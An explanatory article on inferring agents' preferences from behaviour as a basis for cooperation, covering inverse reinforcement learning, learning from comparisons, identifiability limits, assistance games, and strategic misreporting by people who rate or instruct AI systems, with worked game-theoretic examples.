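# Inferring other agents' preferences as a basis for cooperation

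## Why does cooperation require knowing what a partner wants, and how can behaviour reveal it?

Preference inference means using an agent's behaviour to work out what it wants. The agent may be a person, an organisation or a machine. Its preferences are the ranking or numerical scoring of outcomes that we assume guides its choices. Economists call such a scoring a utility function, and machine learning researchers usually call it a reward. Preference inference matters for cooperation because two agents who could both gain by acting together may miss that gain if one misjudges what the other wants.

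*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for building machines that help people and other machines to cooperate, illustrates the failure with a small game. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose between working on problem C and working on problem D. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work on it together. Column wants to work on C, preferably with Row. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

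| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row chooses D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does best with C whatever Row does, getting 1 rather than 0 if Row picks C, and 0.5 rather than 0 if Row picks D. If Row knew this, Row would pick C as well and both would get 1, the highest payoff in the table. Suppose instead that Row knows only its own payoffs and gives probability *p* to Column's choosing C. Choosing C is then worth *p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) to Row, and choosing D is worth 1 − *p*, so C is better only if *p* is above 11/21, or about 0.52. If Row thinks the odds are even, Row will pick D while Column picks C, and Row will get 0 and Column 0.5. They miss the better outcome because Row doesn't know what Column wants, even though neither is greedy or breaks a promise.

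Two partners may know all of each other's payoffs and still need a way to coordinate, such as talking. In the game Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both hunt the stag, but a hunter who goes for it alone does worst, so each will hunt a hare if they expect the other to.

How much players can gain from cooperating depends on how far their interests overlap. In a common-interest game, whatever is better for one player is better for all. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Neither player in the researchers' game can do better than (C, C), but it is strictly a mixed-motive game because the two disagree about what Column should do once Row has chosen D. Only games of pure conflict leave no room for cooperation. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes, and Dafoe and colleagues note that the overwhelming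 majority contain some common interest.

Most games allow far too many strategies for Row to learn Column's strategy by watching, so it is easier to learn the causes of Column's behaviour, including its preferences. Row would not, in principle, need to know those preferences if it could predict Column's actions directly. Asking the partner also has problems. Dafoe and colleagues point out that people probably cannot state their preferences about broad matters completely, and may lack conscious access to some of them. A partner may also gain by misrepresenting what it wants when interests conflict.

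The same agenda distinguishes two kinds of coordination. "Vertical" coordination is between a human and a machine that serves them. Only the human's preferences count, and if the machine's designers succeed in giving it those preferences, the two have a pure common interest. "Horizontal" coordination is between several parties whose interests all count, such as two drivers at a junction, two firms, or two people who each send a machine to negotiate. Most methods for inferring preferences come from work on vertical coordination. Bargaining, trust and credible promises arise mainly in horizontal coordination, which Dafoe and colleagues place at the core of their field.

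### From actions to rewards

The main technical approach is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and finds behaviour that produces high reward. In Stuart Russell's 1998 statement of the problem, the observer has records of what an agent did in a variety of circumstances and what it could sense, along with a model of the environment, and must determine what the agent is optimising.

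In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) first characterised all the reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal. There are a great many, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal. To choose one, they looked for a reward under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by a margin (reviewed in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

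In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) describe an observer that keeps a probability for every candidate reward, rather than choosing one, and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. In their example, an agent keeps choosing an action that leads, by chance, to one of three states. A high reward in any one of them would explain the choice, and the observations don't show which state has it.

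The method needs a list of candidate rewards, with a prior probability for each. It also needs a model of how an agent with a given reward would choose. The standard one is the noisily rational agent (also called Boltzmann-rational), who picks better actions more often but not always:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_R(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_R(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q_R(s,a)$ is the value, under reward *R*, of taking action *a* in situation *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. The sum runs over all available actions. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action for itself. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best action. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the observer's probabilities after seeing the behaviour. For each candidate, the observer multiplies the prior by the probability of every observed action,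 then rescales the results to sum to one.

Take Row and Column again. Before they choose their problems, Row sees Column pick between two seminars, one on C and one on D. Row considers two candidates, equally likely at the start: Column wants C (the C seminar is worth 1 to it and the D seminar 0), or Column wants D (the reverse). Let β be 1. A Column who wants C would pick the C seminar with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), about 0.73, and a Column who wants D would pick it with probability 0.27. Column goes to the C seminar. The posterior that Column wants C is

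$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.73}{0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.27} = 0.73.$$

If Column is as erratic in the game as it was over the seminars, the chance that it will choose C is 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27, or about 0.61. Before the seminar that chance was 0.5, just under the threshold of 0.52, so this one observation has changed Row's best choice from D to C.

The result depends on β. If Row had thought Column chose almost at random, with β at 0.1, the same observation would have raised the posterior only to about 0.52 and the predicted chance of C to barely above 0.50, so Row would have stayed with D.

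Realistic problems have too many candidate rewards to list, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from the posterior. They tested the method on random simulated environments with 10 to 1,000 states. The agents they observed were good but not optimal, because some had stopped learning early and others looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Their estimates came substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. They also proved that an observer acting on the agent's behalf minimises its expected loss by using the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by their posterior probabilities. These results assume that the observed agent is trying to earn reward rather than exploring, and that its way of choosing stays fixed while the observer watches.

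### Learning from comparisons

People have many preferences about things they can't demonstrate. Most people can't do a backflip, for example, but can tell which of two attempts looks better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which clip was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers, trained the agent on that reward, and collected more comparisons. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

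Their formula is the noisily rational one with two options. If the clips have total rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, a person prefers clip 1 with probability

$$\frac{\exp(r_1)}{\exp(r_1) + \exp(r_2)}.$$

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and colleagues corrected it by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. In the original formula, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between the clips grows, but real raters make mistakes at a steady rate however obvious the answer is. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley–Terry model as the canonical way to build the reward models that developers use to train language models.

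Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the formula applies to many kinds of behaviour. A comparison is a choice between two options, and a demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have done. Switching a robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on, so it is evidence that whatever the robot was about to do had a low reward. The observer has to work out which options the person was choosing from, and it can get this wrong. For example, it might infer that someone who takes the bus prefers buses to trains when their town has no trains.

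Researchers now also infer the preferences of language models from their choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asks a model which of two described states of the world it prefers, and presents each pair in both orders to cancel out any habit of picking the first. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to the choices of seven models predicted choices held back from the fitting with an average accuracy of 94.4%. The same paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, so a model's stated preferences may be a poor guide to what it will work for. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) ties choices more closely to behaviour by making twenty models carry out the tasks they choose.

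### One behaviour, several explanations

Even with perfect data, Row cannot separate how strongly Column wants C from how carefully Column chooses, because only the product of β and the reward affects the formula's probabilities. A Column who cares twice as much about C but is half as careful behaves exactly like the original.

The problem is worse with a negative β, which describes an agent that tends to pick what is bad for it. If Row assumes β = −1, Column's trip to the C seminar becomes evidence that Column wants D, with a posterior probability of 0.73. Row's forecast is still that Column will choose C with probability 0.61, because a Column that wants D but tends to choose badly will tend to choose C. Row can therefore play the assurance game equally well under either assumption about β. The assumption matters when Row tries to help Column, such as by offering a trade or taking over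 part of its work, because what helps Column under one assumption harms it under the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this into a general argument. They split an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The same behaviour fits a fully competent agent with reward *R*, an agent with reward −*R* that always minimises its reward, and an agent that follows a fixed rule and wants nothing.

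The preferences of an agent of unknown rationality are unidentifiable, meaning that they stay ambiguous however much data is collected, even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Other ambiguities in IRL are milder. Some make no important difference, such as whether a constant has been added to every reward, and others can be resolved by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments.

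Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour isn't enough to identify what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward together. Any such program must contain enough information to generate the behaviour. Given the behaviour, a few more instructions are enough to describe an agent that follows it as a rule and wants nothing, so that explanation is always among the simplest. They argue, without proving it, that the explanation a sensible person would give is probably longer, since it has to record where the agent goes wrong and by how much. For example, an irrelevant number sways the price people will pay, and it sways them more for chocolate than for wine. Even without that argument, simplicity is no basis for choosing between *R* and −*R*, because flipping the sign of both planner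 and reward adds almost nothing to the program.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker hand in which Alice holds very strong cards, Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him with a big win, and judge from his manner that he has her beaten. The two rewards are exact opposites on this hand, yet both lead her to call. Someone who knew Alice could probably tell which she wanted after seeing her play when she knew Bob's cards, but that judgement already assumes a good deal about how people think. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. Because people often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, they conclude that people must share assumptions of this kind and cannot have learned them from observation alone.

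An observer must therefore assume something about how the agent decides, and that assumption will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that human behaviour is much more complex than any of the standard models, including noisy rationality. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, constructed tiny biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also identified conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Under those conditions, a more accurate model of the person should allow a more accurate inference of the reward.

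Another way is to learn how behaviour relates to wishes from cases where the wishes are known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network on examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards. The network could then infer rewards on simulated robot tasks, even from very poor demonstrations. This method assumes that new agents behave like those in the training examples, instead of making an assumption about how the agent decides. It also requires someone to know the true rewards for the training examples.

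What an observer assumes about how a partner chooses determines how much of the partner's preferences it can recover, and how accurately. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who are still finding out what works. Suppose the observer assumes only that the agent's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero over time. It can then identify the agent's best action, more or less by copying the agent's latest action, but no method can guarantee to recover how the agent values the others. If the agent instead settles into noisily rational choice with a known β, its mistakes become informative, because it makes large ones less often than small ones, and the observer can estimate the whole scale of values. Row needed to know only Column's favourite, but two partners whose favourites clash have to compromise, so each must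 know how the other ranks the remaining options and how much it would mind giving way.

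## What can be learned from a partner who wants to be understood?

The methods described so far assume that the observed agent ignores the observer. A partner who gains from being understood has a reason to act differently. In the researchers' game, Column gets 1 if Row knows that Column wants C, and only 0.5 if Row wrongly picks D. Column might therefore go to the seminar on C even when it has something slightly better to do that afternoon, just so that Row sees it there.

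Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal model of this situation, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Two players, a human and a robot, act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants. At the start, chance draws θ from a prior that both players know, and only the human sees the result. The players then act, together or in turn, and each sees what the other does. The best pair of policies maximises

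$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the environment at step *t*, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the human's and robot's actions, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The robot aims to satisfy the human's desires, not to copy them. If the human wants coffee, the robot's aim is for the human to have it. The human doesn't need to be told to teach, nor the robot to learn, because teaching and learning both increase the reward they share.

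### Why the posterior is enough

Games with hidden information are usually very hard to solve. Each player sees things the other doesn't, so each has to consider everything the other may have seen and concluded. General algorithms for finding the best joint plan take doubly exponential time.

In an assistance game, only θ is private, and it never changes. The robot's posterior already contains everything the past reveals about θ, so the past can affect future rewards only through the current state and that posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot uses only the current state and its posterior. Because the human has seen everything the robot has, the human can work out that posterior too, and so can predict how each possible action would change it.

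This reduces the game to a large problem for a single planner. At every step, the planner has to choose a rule that specifies the human's action for each possible θ. With four actions and six possible values of θ, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that avoids searching through them. Because the human knows θ, the human's best action for each θ follows directly from the robot's plan. In a simulated cooking task with three recipes, the method cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11.

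### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a two-step game to show why teaching is useful. First the human makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. Then the robot makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. Ordinary IRL assumes that the human will do whatever is best on this turn, which is to make two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that sees two staples learns only that θ is below 0.5, and its average estimate becomes 0.25. The best it can do is act on that average, which values a batch of 90 staples at 67.5 and the mixed batch at 50. So it makes 90 staples, which are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to the human, less than the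 mixed batch.

If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total. The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1.

The same reasoning shows when teaching is worthwhile. Adding the human's items to the robot's gives these totals:

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
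| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Making one of each beats making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92. It beats making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, or θ < 51/92. The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. The robot has no reason to change its responses once the human plays this way. After it sees one of each, its average estimate of θ is 0.5, and the mixed batch is best. After it sees two staples, the estimate is about 0.22, and 90 staples is best.

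So a cooperative partner should not behave as ordinary IRL assumes. In this game, though, teaching only raises the total from 69 to about 69.3, averaged over all values of θ, because most values are far enough from 0.5 that the robot can learn what it needs from the efficient choice.

Teaching helped in a simulated navigation task where a robot had to learn which parts of a grid were valuable. The robot used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with both kinds of demonstrator. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A demonstrator who planned a route to help the robot infer the rewards also visited the other good area. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot estimated the rewards more accurately and collected more reward after the instructive demonstrations.

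### Agreeing on what an action means

In Malik and colleagues' cooking task, the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup and cannot say which. The robot starts by preparing meat, which both recipes need. In the optimal solution, a human who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, and a human who wants a sandwich does nothing. Preparing bread would avoid wasting the turn, but bread goes into both recipes, so the robot could not infer which one the human wants.

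The robot has to know that waiting means "sandwich". In simulations with four recipes, pairs made the right meal more than 90% of the time when the human taught this way, even if the human was only noisily rational. When the human acted as though alone, the pairs succeeded about 70% of the time, or about 40% if the human was also noisy. Malik and colleagues found some signs of teaching among real people in a pilot study, but they call this evidence very preliminary.

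A robot that never expects to be taught can leave the human with no way to correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a human and a robot who are building one of two shapes and have one block each left to place. The wide shape needs both blocks at the side, and the tall one needs one at the side and one on top. Let *b* be the robot's prior probability that the human wants the wide shape. A human who wants the wide shape will place a block at the side. A human who wants the tall one, and pays no attention to the robot, is equally likely to choose either place. When the robot sees a block at the side, its posterior for the wide shape is

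$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If *b* is 0.25 and the human starts with the side, the probability that they want the other shape is only 0.4, so the robot still builds the tall shape by putting its own block on top. If the human starts with the top, the robot is certain they want the tall shape and fills in the side. For any *b* below one third, the human gets the tall shape wherever they start.

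The robot can resolve this ambiguity by assuming that the human has thought about how a naive robot would respond. A human who wants the tall shape can start in either place, but the robot might misread a start at the side, so they start on top. The robot can then infer that a block at the side means the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of such reasoning solves the whole game exactly if every goal has its own signalling actions and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. The paperclips game doesn't meet these conditions, since its three actions cannot give a separate signal for every θ and signalling reduces the reward by 0.02.

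The result also depends on the human being very careful. The human's only reason to avoid the side is that a naive robot might misread it. If a misreading is very unlikely, a slightly careless human will often use the side anyway, which makes the signal unreliable.

Both players also need to expect the same signals. In deriving optimal policies, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the two can coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, which they acknowledge is infeasible in practice. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study players who must develop their signals through repeated play. In each round the human sees θ, which may change between rounds, and acts. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and then both see the reward.

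Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the players' total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. Their algorithms guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/*e* of that reward, about 63%, minus a shortfall whose average per round shrinks to zero. The fraction comes from diminishing returns. The assistant's policy can be treated as a list that pairs each human action with a response, and for any θ, the human picks the pair that gives the most reward. Adding a good pair therefore helps less if the list already has many good ones. Efficient algorithms for problems with diminishing returns of this kind can guarantee 1 − 1/*e* of the best possible value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm for assistance games can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

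That limit concerns the worst case, and particular games may be much easier. Agreeing on a code beforehand makes learning faster. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total shortfall after *T* rounds grows like $T^{3/4}$ without a code and like $\sqrt{T}$ with one, so after 10,000 rounds the average shortfall is about 0.1 without a code and 0.01 with one. The guarantee requires a lot of the human, who must follow a prescribed learning algorithm, as the assistant does, and change signals only rarely so that the assistant can keep up.

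### From toy games to people

Until recently, researchers had only solved assistance games with about ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, created one with about 10⁴⁰⁰. A human and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, and only the human can see the plan. They gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each mistake.

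An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm barely helped the human. It had to learn what the human was building and how to help at the same time, from a reward that also depended on the human's actions. Early in training most of its guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates the two problems. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible moves. One part of its neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location, and another predicts what the human will do next. The search uses both predictions to estimate the reward from each possible action. In simulation, the assistant reduced the human's block placements and removals from about 200 to 158 and built about 27% of the house itself. The share of the house completed also rose from 71% to 80%.

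These results depended heavily on the model of the human used to train the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Two assumed that people choose nearly the best actions for reaching their goal, and one of these approximated the noisily rational agent. Both predicted real players' actions badly and built much too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for people. Assistants trained with these two models performed worst. Models that imitated recorded players predicted individual actions well but built too slowly. Models that combined imitation with planning built at nearly the human pace and produced the best assistants.

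Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. Participants didn't know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that the assistant removed the remaining wrong blocks itself after they had removed one or two.

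This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from ordinary behaviour, though the study was small and the task was favourable. The participants had the plan in front of them, so they never had to work out what they wanted, and the reward was simply the number of correct blocks.

An assistant that can talk can also ask about the user's preferences. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) treat this as an assistance game for language models. Their system, REVOIR, asks a question only if it expects the answer to improve its later actions by enough to outweigh the burden on the user. The paperclips game shows how this differs from asking whenever one is unsure. After an efficient human makes two staples, the robot knows only that θ is below 0.5. But learning θ would change the robot's choice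 only if θ were above 4/9, and on average the answer would add just 0.28 to the value of its output. If the burden of answering is greater than that, the robot should act without asking.

In a simulated household where users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of those preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a separate question-answering task, when users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections. Language models simulated the users in both tasks, so real people's preferences may be harder to infer.

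### Several people with different aims

The discussion so far assumes that the human and the robot share a reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their model with the economic problem of an employer whose employee has other desires. A robot in an assistance game has no desires of its own, so the human never loses by being understood. Two firms, or two people who each send a machine to negotiate, could lose by being understood.

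Conflict returns if a robot serves more than one person, even if the robot is perfectly obedient. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that learns from several people's demonstrations and then maximises the sum of their rewards. Each person cares only about their own reward, so each may gain by misleading the robot. In one simulation, a person did best by demonstrating honestly when the other person's wishes overlapped with theirs, but did better with a misleading demonstration when the other person wanted something quite different.

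Even if everyone is honest, the assistant needs a way to settle conflicting requests. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 language models on requests from several users at once. The models had an explicit order of authority, so they did not need to infer how much each person's wishes should count. Even leading models often failed to follow it when requests conflicted.

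People have less reason to mislead a robot if they also care about the direct results of their demonstrations. A second *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* paper, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), analyses this for three people voting on three options, with ties broken at random. Suppose the options are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to Ann, and the other two voters have each chosen a different one of her less favoured options. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average. Voting for her second choice makes it win, which is worth 0.4, so she misreports. But if Ann votes by doing the thing she votes for, and enjoys that as much as she would the robot's doing it, honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and misreporting 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she votes honestly. The share of possible valuations of the options that make misreporting worthwhile falls from a third to a ninth. If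 people care enough about the direct results of their own demonstrations, nobody gains by misleading the robot. However, one demonstration may guide a robot for years, in which case its direct results will matter very little by comparison.

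## Why are preferences hard to infer from strategic behaviour?

Preferences are harder to infer when several players affect one another's results, because each player's best action depends on what the others do. A player's behaviour then reflects both its own preferences and the other players' behaviour, and someone who has seen only one pattern of play may be unable to separate the two influences. A player may also gain if others misjudge its preferences, which gives it a reason to disguise them.

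### Actions that depend on other players

Suppose two colleagues share an office. One of them, the leader, first commits to working in the office on half of all days, chosen at random, and at home on the rest. The other, the follower, knows her policy and decides each morning whether to come in, without knowing where she is that day. Economists call this a Stackelberg game.

He may like company, in which case coming in is worth 2 more to him than staying at home if she is there, and makes no difference if she isn't. Or he may like quiet, in which case coming in is worth 2 more if she is away and makes no difference if she is there. Either way, coming in is worth 1 more on average. If he is noisily rational with β = 1, he comes in with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or about 0.73, under both hypotheses. Years of attendance records wouldn't show which is true, but a change in her policy would:

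| Leader's policy | He comes in if he likes company | He comes in if he likes quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Office half the time | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Always in the office | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Always at home | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Now suppose she wants him in the office as often as possible. She could get 0.88 if she knew what he liked, but only 0.50 if she acted on the wrong guess. Her present policy falls short of the best by 0.15 in both cases, and no other policy guarantees a smaller shortfall.

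*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) proves that, for any fixed policy the leader uses, the follower could have either of two rewards that produce the same responses to that policy but require different policies from the leader. However many responses she observes, no method of analysing them can guarantee her a small loss with probability greater than one half.

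In Bergerault and colleagues' solution, the leader chooses policies partly to learn about the follower's reward. After each response, she re-estimates that reward and picks the policy whose response she expects to learn most from. After *K* observations, her loss is roughly proportional to 1/√*K*, so four times as many observations roughly halve it. They also proved that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest games.

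The guarantee requires a preliminary phase that grows exponentially longer as the follower's choices become more reliable, because a follower who nearly always makes the same choice reveals little about how strongly they prefer it. In a simulated task where rangers had to learn what poachers wanted, the method roughly matched or beat every alternative, including several that were given examples of equilibrium play to learn from.

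Many observers cannot set anyone's policy. They may not even be able to tell whether the players are cooperating or competing, because the same settled behaviour can fit both, as Bergerault and colleagues note. Watching players before they settle helps. An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, infer the rule that determines a group's payoffs, such as a road toll or a platform's bonus scheme, from the group's actions alone. Different rules can lead to identical settled behaviour, but while the players are still learning, each keeps adjusting to what the others have just done. These adjustments contain information about what that player would have earned from other actions.

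### Self-interest or kindness

Seeing an agent with different partners can also help to separate what it wants for itself from what it wants for others. A cook who carries an onion to a colleague may enjoy the task, or may want the colleague to do well. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe such an agent's total reward in a group of *n* as

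$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own reward and $\lambda_i$ is its altruism. An agent with altruism 0 doesn't care about the others' rewards, and one with altruism 1 cares as much about their average reward as its own. An agent with negative altruism will give up some of its own reward to reduce theirs.

Suppose the cook acts as though carrying the onion were worth 1, and that it is worth 1 to the colleague. The cook may value the task at 1 and have no altruism, or may value it at 0 and have an altruism of 1. If the cook then works with someone who has no use for onions, carrying one is worth 1 to the cook in the first case and 0 in the second.

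Villin and Dimitrakakis proved a general version of this. Suppose that every agent appears in two groups, and that the other members behave differently enough in each to change the consequences of its actions. Unlimited data are then enough to identify everyone's altruism exactly, and everyone's own rewards up to a constant. Three groups can be enough. The proof assumes that the agents know one another's rewards, that they respond to one another in a noisily rational way, and that each agent is equally altruistic towards all the others. This last assumption is strong for people, who are often kinder to friends than to strangers. If it fails, changing an agent's partners also changes its altruism.

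Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their method in a simulated kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*, where three slightly hostile artificial chefs worked in pairs. The method received 1,000 recordings, either all from one pair or divided among the three pairs. They then replaced one chef with an AI partner that used the inferred rewards and could be set to any level of altruism. The last column below shows how far the remaining chef's results differed from its results with a partner that knew the true rewards.

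| Method | Error in altruism | Error in own rewards | Error in remaining chef's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| New method, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| Earlier method, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

With the earlier method, making the AI partner more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes did harm, because the partner was trying to satisfy preferences the chef didn't have.

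### Players who gain by being misread

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a pot of money. If the responder accepts, they split the pot that way, and if not, neither gets anything. People often refuse low offers. They may dislike unfairness, or they may want a reputation for refusing so that they get better offers later.

*Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) shows how harmful it can be to confuse a responder's dislike of unfairness with concern for reputation. Suppose the pot is 1 and the responder considers any share *s* below 0.4 unfair. Accepting an unfair share is worth *s* − *F*, where *F* measures dislike of unfairness. Refusing it is worth *I*, the expected reputational benefit. The responder therefore accepts an unfair share only if *s* is greater than *F* + *I*. A responder with *F* = 0.15 and *I* = 0.05 behaves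 exactly like one with *F* = 0.05 and *I* = 0.15, since both refuse anything below 0.2.

Now a new proposer meets the responder for a single game, and both know it will have no effect on later ones. Reputation no longer matters, so the responder will accept anything above *F*. An offer just above 0.15 is safe and leaves the proposer about 0.85. An offer just above 0.05 leaves about 0.95, but the responder will accept it only if reputation was the main motive. If the proposer gives that explanation probability *q*, the low offer is better when 0.95*q* > 0.85, which means *q* is above about 0.895. A proposer who is that confident and wrong will make an offer the responder refuses, and both will get nothing.

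More records of the same kind cannot correct the mistake. The two explanations assign the same probability to each past decision, so the posterior always equals the prior. To tell them apart, the proposer would need to see the responder play when reputation was not at stake. Such observations are the hardest to get, because a responder who cares about reputation has a reason to act like one who hates unfairness whenever future proposers may be watching.

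People whose ratings train an AI system can have a similar reason to mislead. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers a system that learns from several people with different preferences and tries to maximise their average reward. It shows that one dishonest rater can make the policy learned by an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, a rater who disagrees with all the others exaggerates a preference about something nobody really cares about, and this shifts the whole policy towards what that rater wants.

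A method is strategyproof if nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with *k* raters can do *k* times worse than the best policy, so with ten raters it may achieve only a tenth of the possible average reward. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two options. The favoured rater may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and the two options may be almost worthless to everybody.

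In some cases, using the median removes the incentive to misreport. Suppose three people are deciding how formal a chatbot should be, and their ideal settings are 2, 4 and 6. If the developer uses the mean, honest reports give 4, but the person who wants 6 can get it by reporting 12. If the developer uses the median, the result is 4 whether she reports 6 or 12. She could change it only by reporting a number below 4, which would move it further from what she wants. The drawback is that the median would also stay at 4 if she really wanted 12.

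Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate how much each person cares about each feature of the outcome and take the median for each feature. They then choose the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. Errors in the estimates leave a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as each person provides more comparisons. With enough people and enough comparisons from each, the policy approaches the best one. The guarantee requires that the developer can adjust every feature independently, so it would not apply if, for example, making the chatbot more formal also made it less helpful.

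### Probing a partner who can see it coming

The guarantee for informative policies assumes that the follower responds only to the leader's current policy. A follower who expects the leader to use these responses later may respond differently.

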